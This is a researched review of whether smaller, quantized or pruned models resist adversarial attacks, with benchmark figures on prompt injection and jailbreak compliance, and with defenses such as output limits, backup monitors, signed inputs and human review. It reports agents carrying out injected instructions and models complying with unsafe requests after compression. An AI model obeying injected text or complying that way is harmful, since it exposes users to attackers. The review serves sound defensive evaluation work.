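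Results on prompt injection are less consistent. In *INFUSE* (2026), a benchmark for agents, attacks succeeded 26.3% of the time against GPT-5 but 8.4% against its smaller version, GPT-5-Nano. *Where You Inject Matters* (2026), which used one fixed injected text, found the reverse for another small model. GPT-5-mini followed the injected text in 19.0% of coding tests and 21.5% of workflow tests, compared with 12.2% and 3.8% for the newer GPT-5.4. In *RIPA* (2026), a study of robots controlled by language models, a Llama model with 70 billion parameters failed every test, while one with 8 billion resisted one type of injection but not the others. The models in these comparisons differ in training as well as size. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (2026), based on a large public competition, concludes that model family and training affect robustness more than capability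 does.

A low attack success rate can also mean that the model is incompetent. *Silent Egress* (2026) argues that models that use tools more reliably may carry out injected instructions more reliably too. A weak agent might fail to carry out an injection because it can complete neither the injected task nor its user's task. *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild* (2026) found that models often failed on complex web pages before producing any usable output. On pages reduced to plain text, small models followed injected instructions 8.0% of the time, compared with 2.4% to 3.4% for the other groups of models. Testers should report how often an agent completes its legitimate task alongside the attack success rate.

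Even the ranking of models depends on the test. In May 2026, Cisco, which sells security products, compared 15 closed models using single prompts and longer conversations in which the attacker adapted to the replies. According to Help Net Security's *Frontier AI models collapse under multi-turn AI attacks, Cisco finds*, attacks on Gemini 3 Pro succeeded about 18% of the time with single prompts and 73% of the time in conversations. Amazon's Nova 2 Lite did relatively badly on single prompts but had the lowest attack success rate in conversations, at about 8%. Turning on Grok 4.1 Fast's reasoning mode roughly halved its rate from 88%. The developers do not publish these models' sizes, so the comparison cannot isolate the effect of size.

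### Quantized language models

In *Jagged Robustness*, Agnihotri, Xu and Vath (2026) measured the percentage of unsafe requests that two sizes of Qwen3 complied with before and after quantization. AWQ is a 4-bit quantization method that protects the weights that most affect the output.

| Precision | 4 billion parameters: complied | 1.7 billion parameters: complied | 1.7 billion parameters: incoherent replies |
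|---|---|---|---|
| 16-bit | 14.67 | 56.67 | 3.11 |
| 8-bit | 13.33 | 59.78 | 3.78 |
| 4-bit, AWQ | 11.00 | 60.22 | 7.55 |
| 4-bit, simple rounding | 19.00 | 77.56 | 42.00 |

For the larger model, the increase from 14.67% to 19.00% is a difference of 13 requests out of 300 and could be due to chance. After simple 4-bit rounding, the smaller model complied much more often, but many of its replies were repetitive nonsense, so some of that compliance may have been useless to an attacker.

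The team also searched for added text that would make the 4-bit version of the larger model comply while the original refused. On 426 new requests, the text widened the gap between the two from 8.2 to 13.6 points, mostly because the original refused more often. The scoring method made a larger difference, since a judge model counted 46% of the 4-bit model's replies as compliance, while a program that checked only for refusal phrases counted 80%.

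In other tests, quantization had little effect unless the precision was very low. In *Adversarial Contrastive Learning for LLM Quantization Attacks* (2026), the jailbreak success rate for an untampered Llama model with 3 billion parameters was 3.1% at 16-bit precision and 2.7% to 4.8% in the 4-bit and 8-bit versions. Human raters in *Investigating the Impact of Quantization Methods on the Safety and Reliability* (2025) found that one 4-bit method reduced a Llama model's safety by less than 0.5%. A 2-bit method did worse and produced many more errors.

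### Pruned language models

Removing whole layers can make a model refuse fewer unsafe prompts, even when nobody designs an attack. Dhoka, Pandhare and colleagues (2026), in *What Breaks and What Comes Back*, removed 12.5% to 25% of the layer blocks from four chat models with 1.2 to 1.7 billion parameters. The original models refused 66% to 97% of unsafe prompts, and the pruned ones refused 29% to 51%. The pruned models also kept at most 5% of their original scores for calling tools correctly, which would have made it hard for them to carry out an injected instruction but would also have made them useless as agents.

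Retraining restored some refusals, but how many depended on the training data. The original Qwen model refused 97% of unsafe prompts and 51% of harmless ones. Retraining with examples of refusals brought back both kinds of refusal, while a version retrained without them refused 50% of unsafe prompts and 6% of harmless ones. Developers need to measure both rates, because a model that refuses everything would look perfectly safe if tested only on unsafe prompts. Scores on ordinary tasks can't replace these measurements. *UniComp* (von Rad, Cao and Geiger, 2026) tested seven compression techniques on more than 40 datasets and found that models could keep their performance without staying as safe.

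Pruning can make a model refuse more often if engineers choose which weights to remove with that goal. In *Pruning Unsafe Tickets* (2026), this kind of pruning raised the refusal rate on one dataset from 55.7% to 93.2%. The gains can disappear when developers add other protections. *Safety-Potential Pruning for Enhancing Safety Prompts Against VLM Jailbreaking Without Retraining* (2026) reports that a version of Vicuna, a text-only model, resisted jailbreaks slightly better with half its weights removed, but did worse than the original when both received a prompt telling them to be safe.

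### Narrowing what the model can do

Developers can also reduce the harm from a successful attack without making the model harder to fool. For example, a company could sort its incoming email with an agent that reads, answers and forwards messages, or with a classifier that can only label them "urgent", "ordinary" or "spam". If attacks succeed against each system 10% of the time, 1,000 malicious emails would cause 100 errors in either one. The agent could send contracts to a stranger, while the classifier would put messages in the wrong folder.

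A small model may be good enough for some tasks. In Howe and colleagues' worst training runs, the classifier with 7.6 million parameters labelled 98.0% of Spam messages correctly, compared with 99.0% for the one with 11.6 billion. On IMDB, the smaller model scored 86.1% and the larger one 95.5%.

Limiting the consequences is useful even for a model that resists most attacks, because attackers can keep trying. In the public competition, attacks on agents that used tools succeeded 4.82% of the time. If each attempt independently had that chance of success, 50 attempts would have about a 92% chance of producing at least one success.

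Ordinary software has to enforce the limits. An instruction in the prompt not to send email is weak protection, since attackers write their text to override such instructions. Withholding access to the email account and having a separate program reject any output that is not on a list of permitted labels is safer. Developers can then state the worst possible output in advance, which they can rarely do for a model that writes freely or uses many tools.

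Fixed outputs offer little protection when a single label has serious consequences. If a classifier decides whether to release a payment or let a file past a malware filter, an attacker only needs to change that one answer. A model without tools can still write a false summary that a doctor relies on, or reveal confidential text from its prompt to the user.

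## How an adopter can weigh accuracy against resistance

A simpler model is worth adopting as a defense only if it prevents more harm under attack than it causes through extra errors on ordinary inputs. To judge this, an adopter has to work out who could alter the inputs, test the candidate models against the changes those people could make, and estimate the harm from each kind of error. The adopter should also consider other defenses, because some don't reduce accuracy.

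### Who could alter the inputs

The adopter can begin by listing everyone who can affect an input before it reaches the model, what they can change and what they would gain. For a malware detector, the list includes the author of every malicious file. For a model that reads mammograms, it is mainly people who work at the hospital or have broken into its network.

Most of the evidence suggests that real attackers use simple methods. In *Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients*, Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues (2022) argue that this is why security staff have not prioritized defenses against adversarial inputs. When they presented the paper in 2023, they said they had searched the AI Incident Database, a public record of AI failures, and found no incident involving gradients or adversarial examples.

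Apruzzese and colleagues also examined web pages that had left a commercial phishing detector uncertain. They count 9,000 such pages in July 2022, whereas the NIST taxonomy gives 4,600. Most were unlike anything in the detector's training data. But this sample could easily miss skilled attackers, because anyone who used gradients successfully would have made the detector confident that the page was harmless, and the page would never have reached the analysts. They acknowledge that they cannot yet prove their claim.

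Attacks on face recognition also tend to be simple. According to NIST (2025), the identity-checking service ID.me found more than 80,000 attempts in the second half of 2020 to fool its checks with masks, deepfakes or pictures of someone else. US prosecutors say a New Jersey man later wore wigs to get fake driving licences past the service, as part of a $2.5 million fraud.

Published "real-world" attacks also need careful reading. *You Don't Need Robust Machine Learning to Manage Adversarial Attack Risks* (2023) reviews well-known cases, mostly from MITRE ATLAS, a public catalogue of attacks on AI. In some cases, the attack would not have achieved a real attacker's goal. In others, academics attacked a working product, but it is unclear who else would have a reason to do so.

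Simple attacks can be effective. In a 2021 contest to evade a phishing detector without seeing inside it, the winning team needed 320 queries and the third-placed team 608. Apruzzese and colleagues report that both teams relied only on their knowledge of phishing. Automated black-box attacks typically need fewer than 1,000 queries, according to NIST. An attacker can also use trial and error instead of the model's gradient, as *Evaluating the Robustness of a Production Malware Detection System* (2025) points out.

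elShehaby and Matrawy consider gradient attacks impractical against intrusion detectors, because outsiders can neither see the model nor query it. They expect blind changes, which require no knowledge of the model, and say this strengthens the case for their simple detector. It also weakens their evidence, since they tested that detector only with gradient attacks.

State attackers may have more resources than ordinary criminals and different aims. RAND's *Adversarial artificial intelligence* (2026), a study for the UK foreign ministry, warns that attacks on AI in military systems and critical infrastructure could undermine strategic stability. A lack of public incidents is little reassurance for adopters in those fields.

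### Testing the candidates fairly

Suppose a simplified model classifies 93% of clean inputs correctly and the original classifies 96%. The adopter should compare the simplified model with another version that gives up the same three points, such as the original adversarially trained until its clean accuracy also falls to 93%. If that version withstands attacks better, simplification is a poor way to trade accuracy for resistance. When comparing detectors, the tester should also set them all to the same false-alarm rate.

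The tester should then run adaptive, gradient-free and transfer attacks on each candidate. The transfer attacks should be computed on the other candidates and on any public model the candidate was built from. The tester should also try ordinary tricks, such as cropping, blurring or adding harmless content.

The attacks should produce only inputs that could exist. For network traffic, NIST describes a tool called FENCE that keeps related features, such as totals and averages, consistent with each other.

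The test also needs enough inputs. If 40 of 100 attacks on a model succeed, the 95% margin of error is about 10 points either way, so another model with a 45% attack success rate may be no worse. With 1,000 attacks, the margin falls to about 3 points.

In *Trustworthy Machine Learning*, a doctoral thesis on safety-critical systems, Meyers (2025) concludes that common robustness metrics poorly predict how models perform under real attack. Meyers proposes a measure for predicting failure, which developers can use to reject vulnerable designs early.

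### Pricing the errors

Take two invented models. Model A makes errors on 2% of clean inputs and 80% of attacked ones. Model B, a simpler one, makes errors on 4% and 40%. The better choice depends on how many inputs attackers alter:

| Attacked inputs out of 10,000 | Errors by A | Errors by B |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 200 | 400 |
| 100 | 278 | 436 |
| 476 | 571 | 571 |
| 1,000 | 980 | 760 |

If every error costs the same, B is better once attackers alter more than about 4.8% of inputs. In general, the threshold is

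threshold = c / (c + k · a)

Here c is the simpler model's extra error rate on clean inputs, a is the reduction in its error rate on attacked inputs, and k is the harm from an error on an attacked input divided by the harm from an ordinary error. With c = 2, a = 40 and k = 1, the threshold is 2/42, or 4.8%. If an error under attack does ten times as much harm as an ordinary one (k = 10), the threshold is 2/402, or about 0.5%.

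Errors caused by attackers often do more harm than random ones, because attackers choose the cases that benefit them. A spam filter's random mistake may let through a clumsy advertisement, but a fraudster who evades the filter has probably written a message to steal a password.

Adopters rarely know the attack rate, so the formula is often more useful for finding how much worse an error under attack must be to justify a more resistant model. Suppose a hospital processes 100,000 scans and believes that attackers would alter at most 10 of them. Model B would prevent about 4 errors on those 10 scans and cause about 2,000 extra errors on the rest. It would be worth using only if an error under attack did at least 500 times as much harm as an ordinary one. The hospital can judge whether that is plausible without knowing the exact attack rate.

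### Missed tumours and false alarms

Treating all errors as equally harmful can hide the most important difference between two models. Suppose 100 of 10,000 patients have a tumour. One model misses 10 tumours and raises 190 false alarms, and another misses 40 and raises 160. Both make 200 errors, an error rate of 2%. If a missed tumour does as much harm as 50 false alarms, the first model's errors do as much harm as 690 false alarms, and the second's as much as 2,160.

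An adopter can weigh different errors against each other without assigning them monetary values. A hospital, for example, could ask its doctors how many unnecessary follow-up examinations they would accept to avoid one missed tumour. It should apply the answer separately to clean and attacked scans, because an attacker may cause mostly one kind of error. An attacker could hide a tumour to harm a patient, or add one to bill for unnecessary treatment.

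Attackers alter malicious files to evade malware detectors, so evasion causes missed malware rather than false alarms on harmless files. A company can therefore estimate the harm from false alarms through ordinary use, but it needs attack tests to estimate the harm from missed malware.

### When attackers respond to the defense

The threshold is based on a fixed attack rate, but attackers change their behaviour when a defense lowers their chances of success. Suppose a successful attack on model A or B earns the attacker $10 and each attempt costs $5. An attempt earns $3 on average against A but loses $1 against B, so a rational attacker would not attack B. Model B then prevents far more harm than one would estimate from its 40% error rate.

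If each attempt costs only $1, attacks on both models remain profitable. Repeated attempts may also more than offset the protection from B. With five independent attempts, the chance of at least one success is almost 100% against A and 92% against B. Halving the success rate of a single attempt would achieve little unless the system also limits the number of attempts.

Attackers may also switch to a method that the tester did not include, in which case the 40% figure would no longer apply and B might do no better than A. Apruzzese and colleagues recommend estimating the resources that attacks and defenses require, including people's time as well as queries and computation. They see some value in defenses that stop only attackers with limited knowledge, because such attackers are more common.

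A successful defense can also mislead the company using it. If attacks stop after the company adopts B, it will record a low attack rate, which will make A look like the better choice. But the attacks may return if the company switches back to A.

### What adversarial training costs in robot control

Adversarial training usually protects against small changes to the input better than simplification does, but it can reduce clean accuracy too much for a robot to work safely. In *Revisiting the Adversarial Robustness-Accuracy Tradeoff in Robot Learning* (2022), Lechner, Amini and colleagues trained 456 models for three robot tasks to see whether newer training methods had solved this problem.

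In a driving simulator, networks steered a car using images from its camera. The team counted how often the car left the road when it was not under attack, with 100 runs in each of four conditions: summer, winter, autumn and night. Most networks with ordinary training stayed on the road in all 200 summer and winter runs. After adversarial training with large budgets, no network drove safely. Adversarial training did even more damage in autumn and at night, which were absent from the training data.

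After adversarial training with large budgets, the baseline network, which had 440,000 parameters, crashed more often than both an enlarged version with 7.7 million and a vision transformer with 2 million. An adopter who plans to use adversarial training should therefore be cautious about also shrinking the network.

The second task was recognizing hand gestures that switch a robot's operating mode. The team attacked the networks with a multi-step version of FGSM that could change each pixel value by up to 8 grey levels. The table gives selected results in percent. The strongest training method also altered the network's weights during training.

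| Network | Parameters | Training | Clean | Attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 24 million | Ordinary | 93.5 | 2.3 |
| | | Adversarial, budget 4 | 68.6 | 77.0 |
| Small transformer | 22 million | Ordinary | 94.1 | 0.8 |
| | | Adversarial, budget 8, weights altered | 66.6 | 61.4 |
| Large transformer | 304 million | Ordinary | 85.9 | 20.8 |
| | | Adversarial, budget 8, weights altered | 88.9 | 89.7 |

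(The attacked figures can exceed the clean ones because the clean images came from a separate, newly collected set.)

Lechner and colleagues conclude that the loss of clean accuracy still outweighs the gain in robustness, but that judgment depends on how often attacks occur. If all errors are equally harmful, the adversarially trained ResNet-50 is better than the ordinary one, by the threshold formula, only when attackers alter more than about 25% of images. The threshold is about 5.5% for the adversarially trained large transformer compared with the ordinary small one. These figures are rough, because the clean and attacked images differ and a stronger attack might succeed more often. Still, the large transformer's clean accuracy was only 5 points below that of the best ordinary network, so the trade-off was much less severe with a large model and a better training method.

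In the third task, a robot chose one of seven movements based on 541 laser distance readings. The team trained the network so that it could provably never choose to move forward when the readings showed an obstacle ahead. Earlier tests on the physical robot suggested that it needed at least 80% accuracy to work acceptably. Ordinary networks of the standard design reached 83% to 85%. The provably safe versions reached 76% to 79% with the two looser definitions of an obstacle, but only 52% to 54% with the strictest. Making the network 16 times as large raised accuracy by only about 2 points.

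An engineer could probably get the same guarantee more simply. The rule depends only on the laser readings, so a few lines of ordinary code could check them and block any command to move forward that would break the rule. The network could then keep its ordinary training, although the robot might stop more often.

### A simple controller as a backup

That idea extends to a complete backup controller. A complex model controls the vehicle most of the time, and a simple controller that engineers have verified takes over when the vehicle approaches danger:

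1. The complex model proposes a command.
2. A monitor, written as ordinary software, calculates whether the simple controller could still bring the vehicle to safety after that command.
3. If it could, the vehicle carries out the command.
4. If not, the simple controller takes over until the vehicle is safe again.

A drone that flies at 10 metres per second and can brake at 2 metres per second squared needs 25 metres to stop, plus 5 metres if switching controllers takes half a second. The monitor therefore has to hand control to the simple controller at least 30 metres from an obstacle. An attack may make the complex model fly the drone towards a wall, but the simple controller will stop it before it gets there.

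Adding a monitor and a backup to the main model gives the adopter many of the benefits of a simple model without its lower accuracy in ordinary use. Engineers have to verify only those two parts, which can be far smaller than the main model. The vehicle may still lose some performance, because a cautious monitor sometimes overrules safe commands.

The design needs a safe state that the vehicle can always reach. A delivery robot can stop, but an aeroplane's backup has to keep it flying. For a diagnosis, the closest equivalent is to refer the scan to a doctor. The monitor also needs true readings. If an attacker hides the wall from the drone's distance sensor, the monitor will not switch to the backup in time. An attacker who creates false obstacles can trigger the backup repeatedly and stop the vehicle from doing its job.

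### Protecting the inputs

Input authentication can stop some attacks before they reach the model. A scanner can attach a digital signature to each image, and the hospital's software can reject any image that no longer matches its signature. This would block edits of any size made between the scanner and the model, without lowering the model's accuracy. It offers no protection if the attacker controls the scanner or steals its signing key. It is also of little use for detecting malware or filtering email, because the attacker writes the original file or message.

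With redundant sensors, an attacker must fool several devices at once. If attacks on a camera and a radar each succeed 40% of the time, independently of each other, both succeed 16% of the time. The benefit is smaller if one trick works on both. Running two models on the same camera image gives weaker protection than using two sensors, because attacks often transfer between models. Redundant sensors will also sometimes disagree when there is no attack. If each gives a wrong reading 2% of the time, the two will disagree about 4% of the time, so the system needs a safe way to respond when they do.

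Developers can slow black-box attacks by giving outsiders less information. In *Machine learning principles*, the UK's National Cyber Security Centre recommends returning only the answer the user needs, without detailed scores, and limiting the query rate of users who behave suspiciously. At 10 queries a day, an attack that takes 1,000 queries would last 100 days. An attacker could shorten this by using many accounts, and a transfer attack may need no queries.

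### What human reviewers can catch

Human review works best when the model's output shows that it is uncertain or when the alteration is obvious. In *How stealthy is stealthy?* (2025), 127 people rated how altered a set of pictures looked. More than half described the changes made by two black-box attacks, SimBA and an l∞ version of Square Attack, as "very much visible", but many failed to notice those made by a third, ECLIPSE. The rating task also prompted participants to look for changes, which a busy analyst may not do.

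Reviewers cannot check every input. Checking one month's 9,000 uncertain phishing pages at two minutes each would take 300 hours, or roughly two full-time analysts. Sending reviewers only uncertain cases saves time but misses attacks that make the model confidently wrong. Automatic detectors are not an easy solution either, since NIST cites evidence that detecting adversarial inputs is as difficult as defending against them.

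### Combining defenses

Most of these measures work alongside a simpler model:

| Defense | Protects against | Main gap | Use with a simpler model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial training | Changes like those in training | Larger or different changes | Yes, if the model has enough capacity |
| Signed inputs | Changes after signing | Inputs that the attacker creates | Yes |
| Redundant sensors | Attacks on one sensor | Attacks that fool every sensor | Yes |
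| Human review | Visible changes and uncertain cases | Confident errors | Yes, but more errors may mean more work |
| Backup controller | Dangerous commands | False readings, or no safe state | Yes, and the backup itself should be simple |

A system can also use both simple and complex models. Apruzzese and colleagues describe Facebook's spam detection system, in which every layer combines machine learning with other methods. The first layers block attacks at scale, such as repeated queries. Deep learning is most useful in the last layer, which only a few events reach. The system does not respond immediately, so a spammer has trouble telling which layer stopped a message.

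An attacker has to get past every layer of a defense. If each of three layers misses 30% of attacks independently, only 2.7% get through. If all three miss the same attacks, 30% still get through, so the layers should rely on different evidence. A monotone model that counts suspicious features and a network that processes the whole message are a better pair than two networks trained on the same text.

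### What official guidance says about simpler models

Official advice treats simplicity as one consideration among several. The *Guidelines for secure AI system development*, published in 2023 by Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) and partners from other countries, advise developers to consider how a model's architecture and number of parameters affect its ability to cope with changes in its inputs. They do not specify whether larger or smaller models cope better, but they suggest that simpler, more transparent models may have benefits because large ones are harder to interpret. They also advise developers to consider adversarial training, and to restrict what an AI component can do, with fail-safes that do not use AI if necessary.

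In its principles, NCSC tells developers to justify a model's complexity by the performance they need, to start with classical, easily interpreted methods where possible, and to consider pruning if they need a complex network. It warns that a model with too much capacity for its data may behave unreliably on a larger share of possible inputs, and that one with too little will perform poorly. It also cautions that pruning can affect performance and that most experience with it comes from academic research.

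This advice is sensible when choosing between models that perform equally well. It is a weaker reason to give up accuracy in the hope of resisting attacks, and the mixed results for pruned networks are a reason to take NCSC's caution seriously.

NIST identifies three main defenses that have held up against stronger attacks: adversarial training, randomized smoothing and formal verification. Simplification is not one of them, but NIST notes that formal verification scales badly, which is an indirect reason to prefer small networks. In a separate presentation, Vassilev, who led the NIST taxonomy, says that an organization cannot maximize both robustness and accuracy, or both robustness and explainability, and has to set priorities.

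Article 15 of the EU AI Act will require high-risk systems to have an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity, including measures against adversarial inputs where appropriate. It mentions backup and fail-safe plans as ways to make a system robust. It does not call for simpler models, so a developer who simplifies a model would have to show that it is accurate enough as well as resistant.

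### When simplification is a reasonable choice

Simplification is easiest to justify when it reduces accuracy only slightly and blocks an attack that adversaries actually use. A monotone malware detector is a good example if attackers mainly add harmless content and the company can tolerate more missed malware. A small network also makes sense for a controller when engineers can verify the resulting controller.

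A clinic that cannot do adversarial training could reasonably choose a small network if that network diagnoses patients as well as a large one, but the clinic should still digitally sign its scans to block larger edits. A company that only needs to sort email can use a model with a few fixed labels.

Simplification is a poor choice when attacks are rare and ordinary errors are serious, as in the hospital with 100,000 scans. It is also a poor choice for a camera-based system whose attackers can make large changes, such as putting stickers on road signs. Developers who compress a network to fit a small device should retest its robustness afterwards.

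An adopter should reject a simplified model if its resistance has been tested only against weak attacks, or if adversarial training gives a larger model better resistance at the same clean accuracy. If the main danger is an agent that can send money or delete files, the adopter should remove those permissions or require a person to approve each use, rather than switch to a smaller language model.
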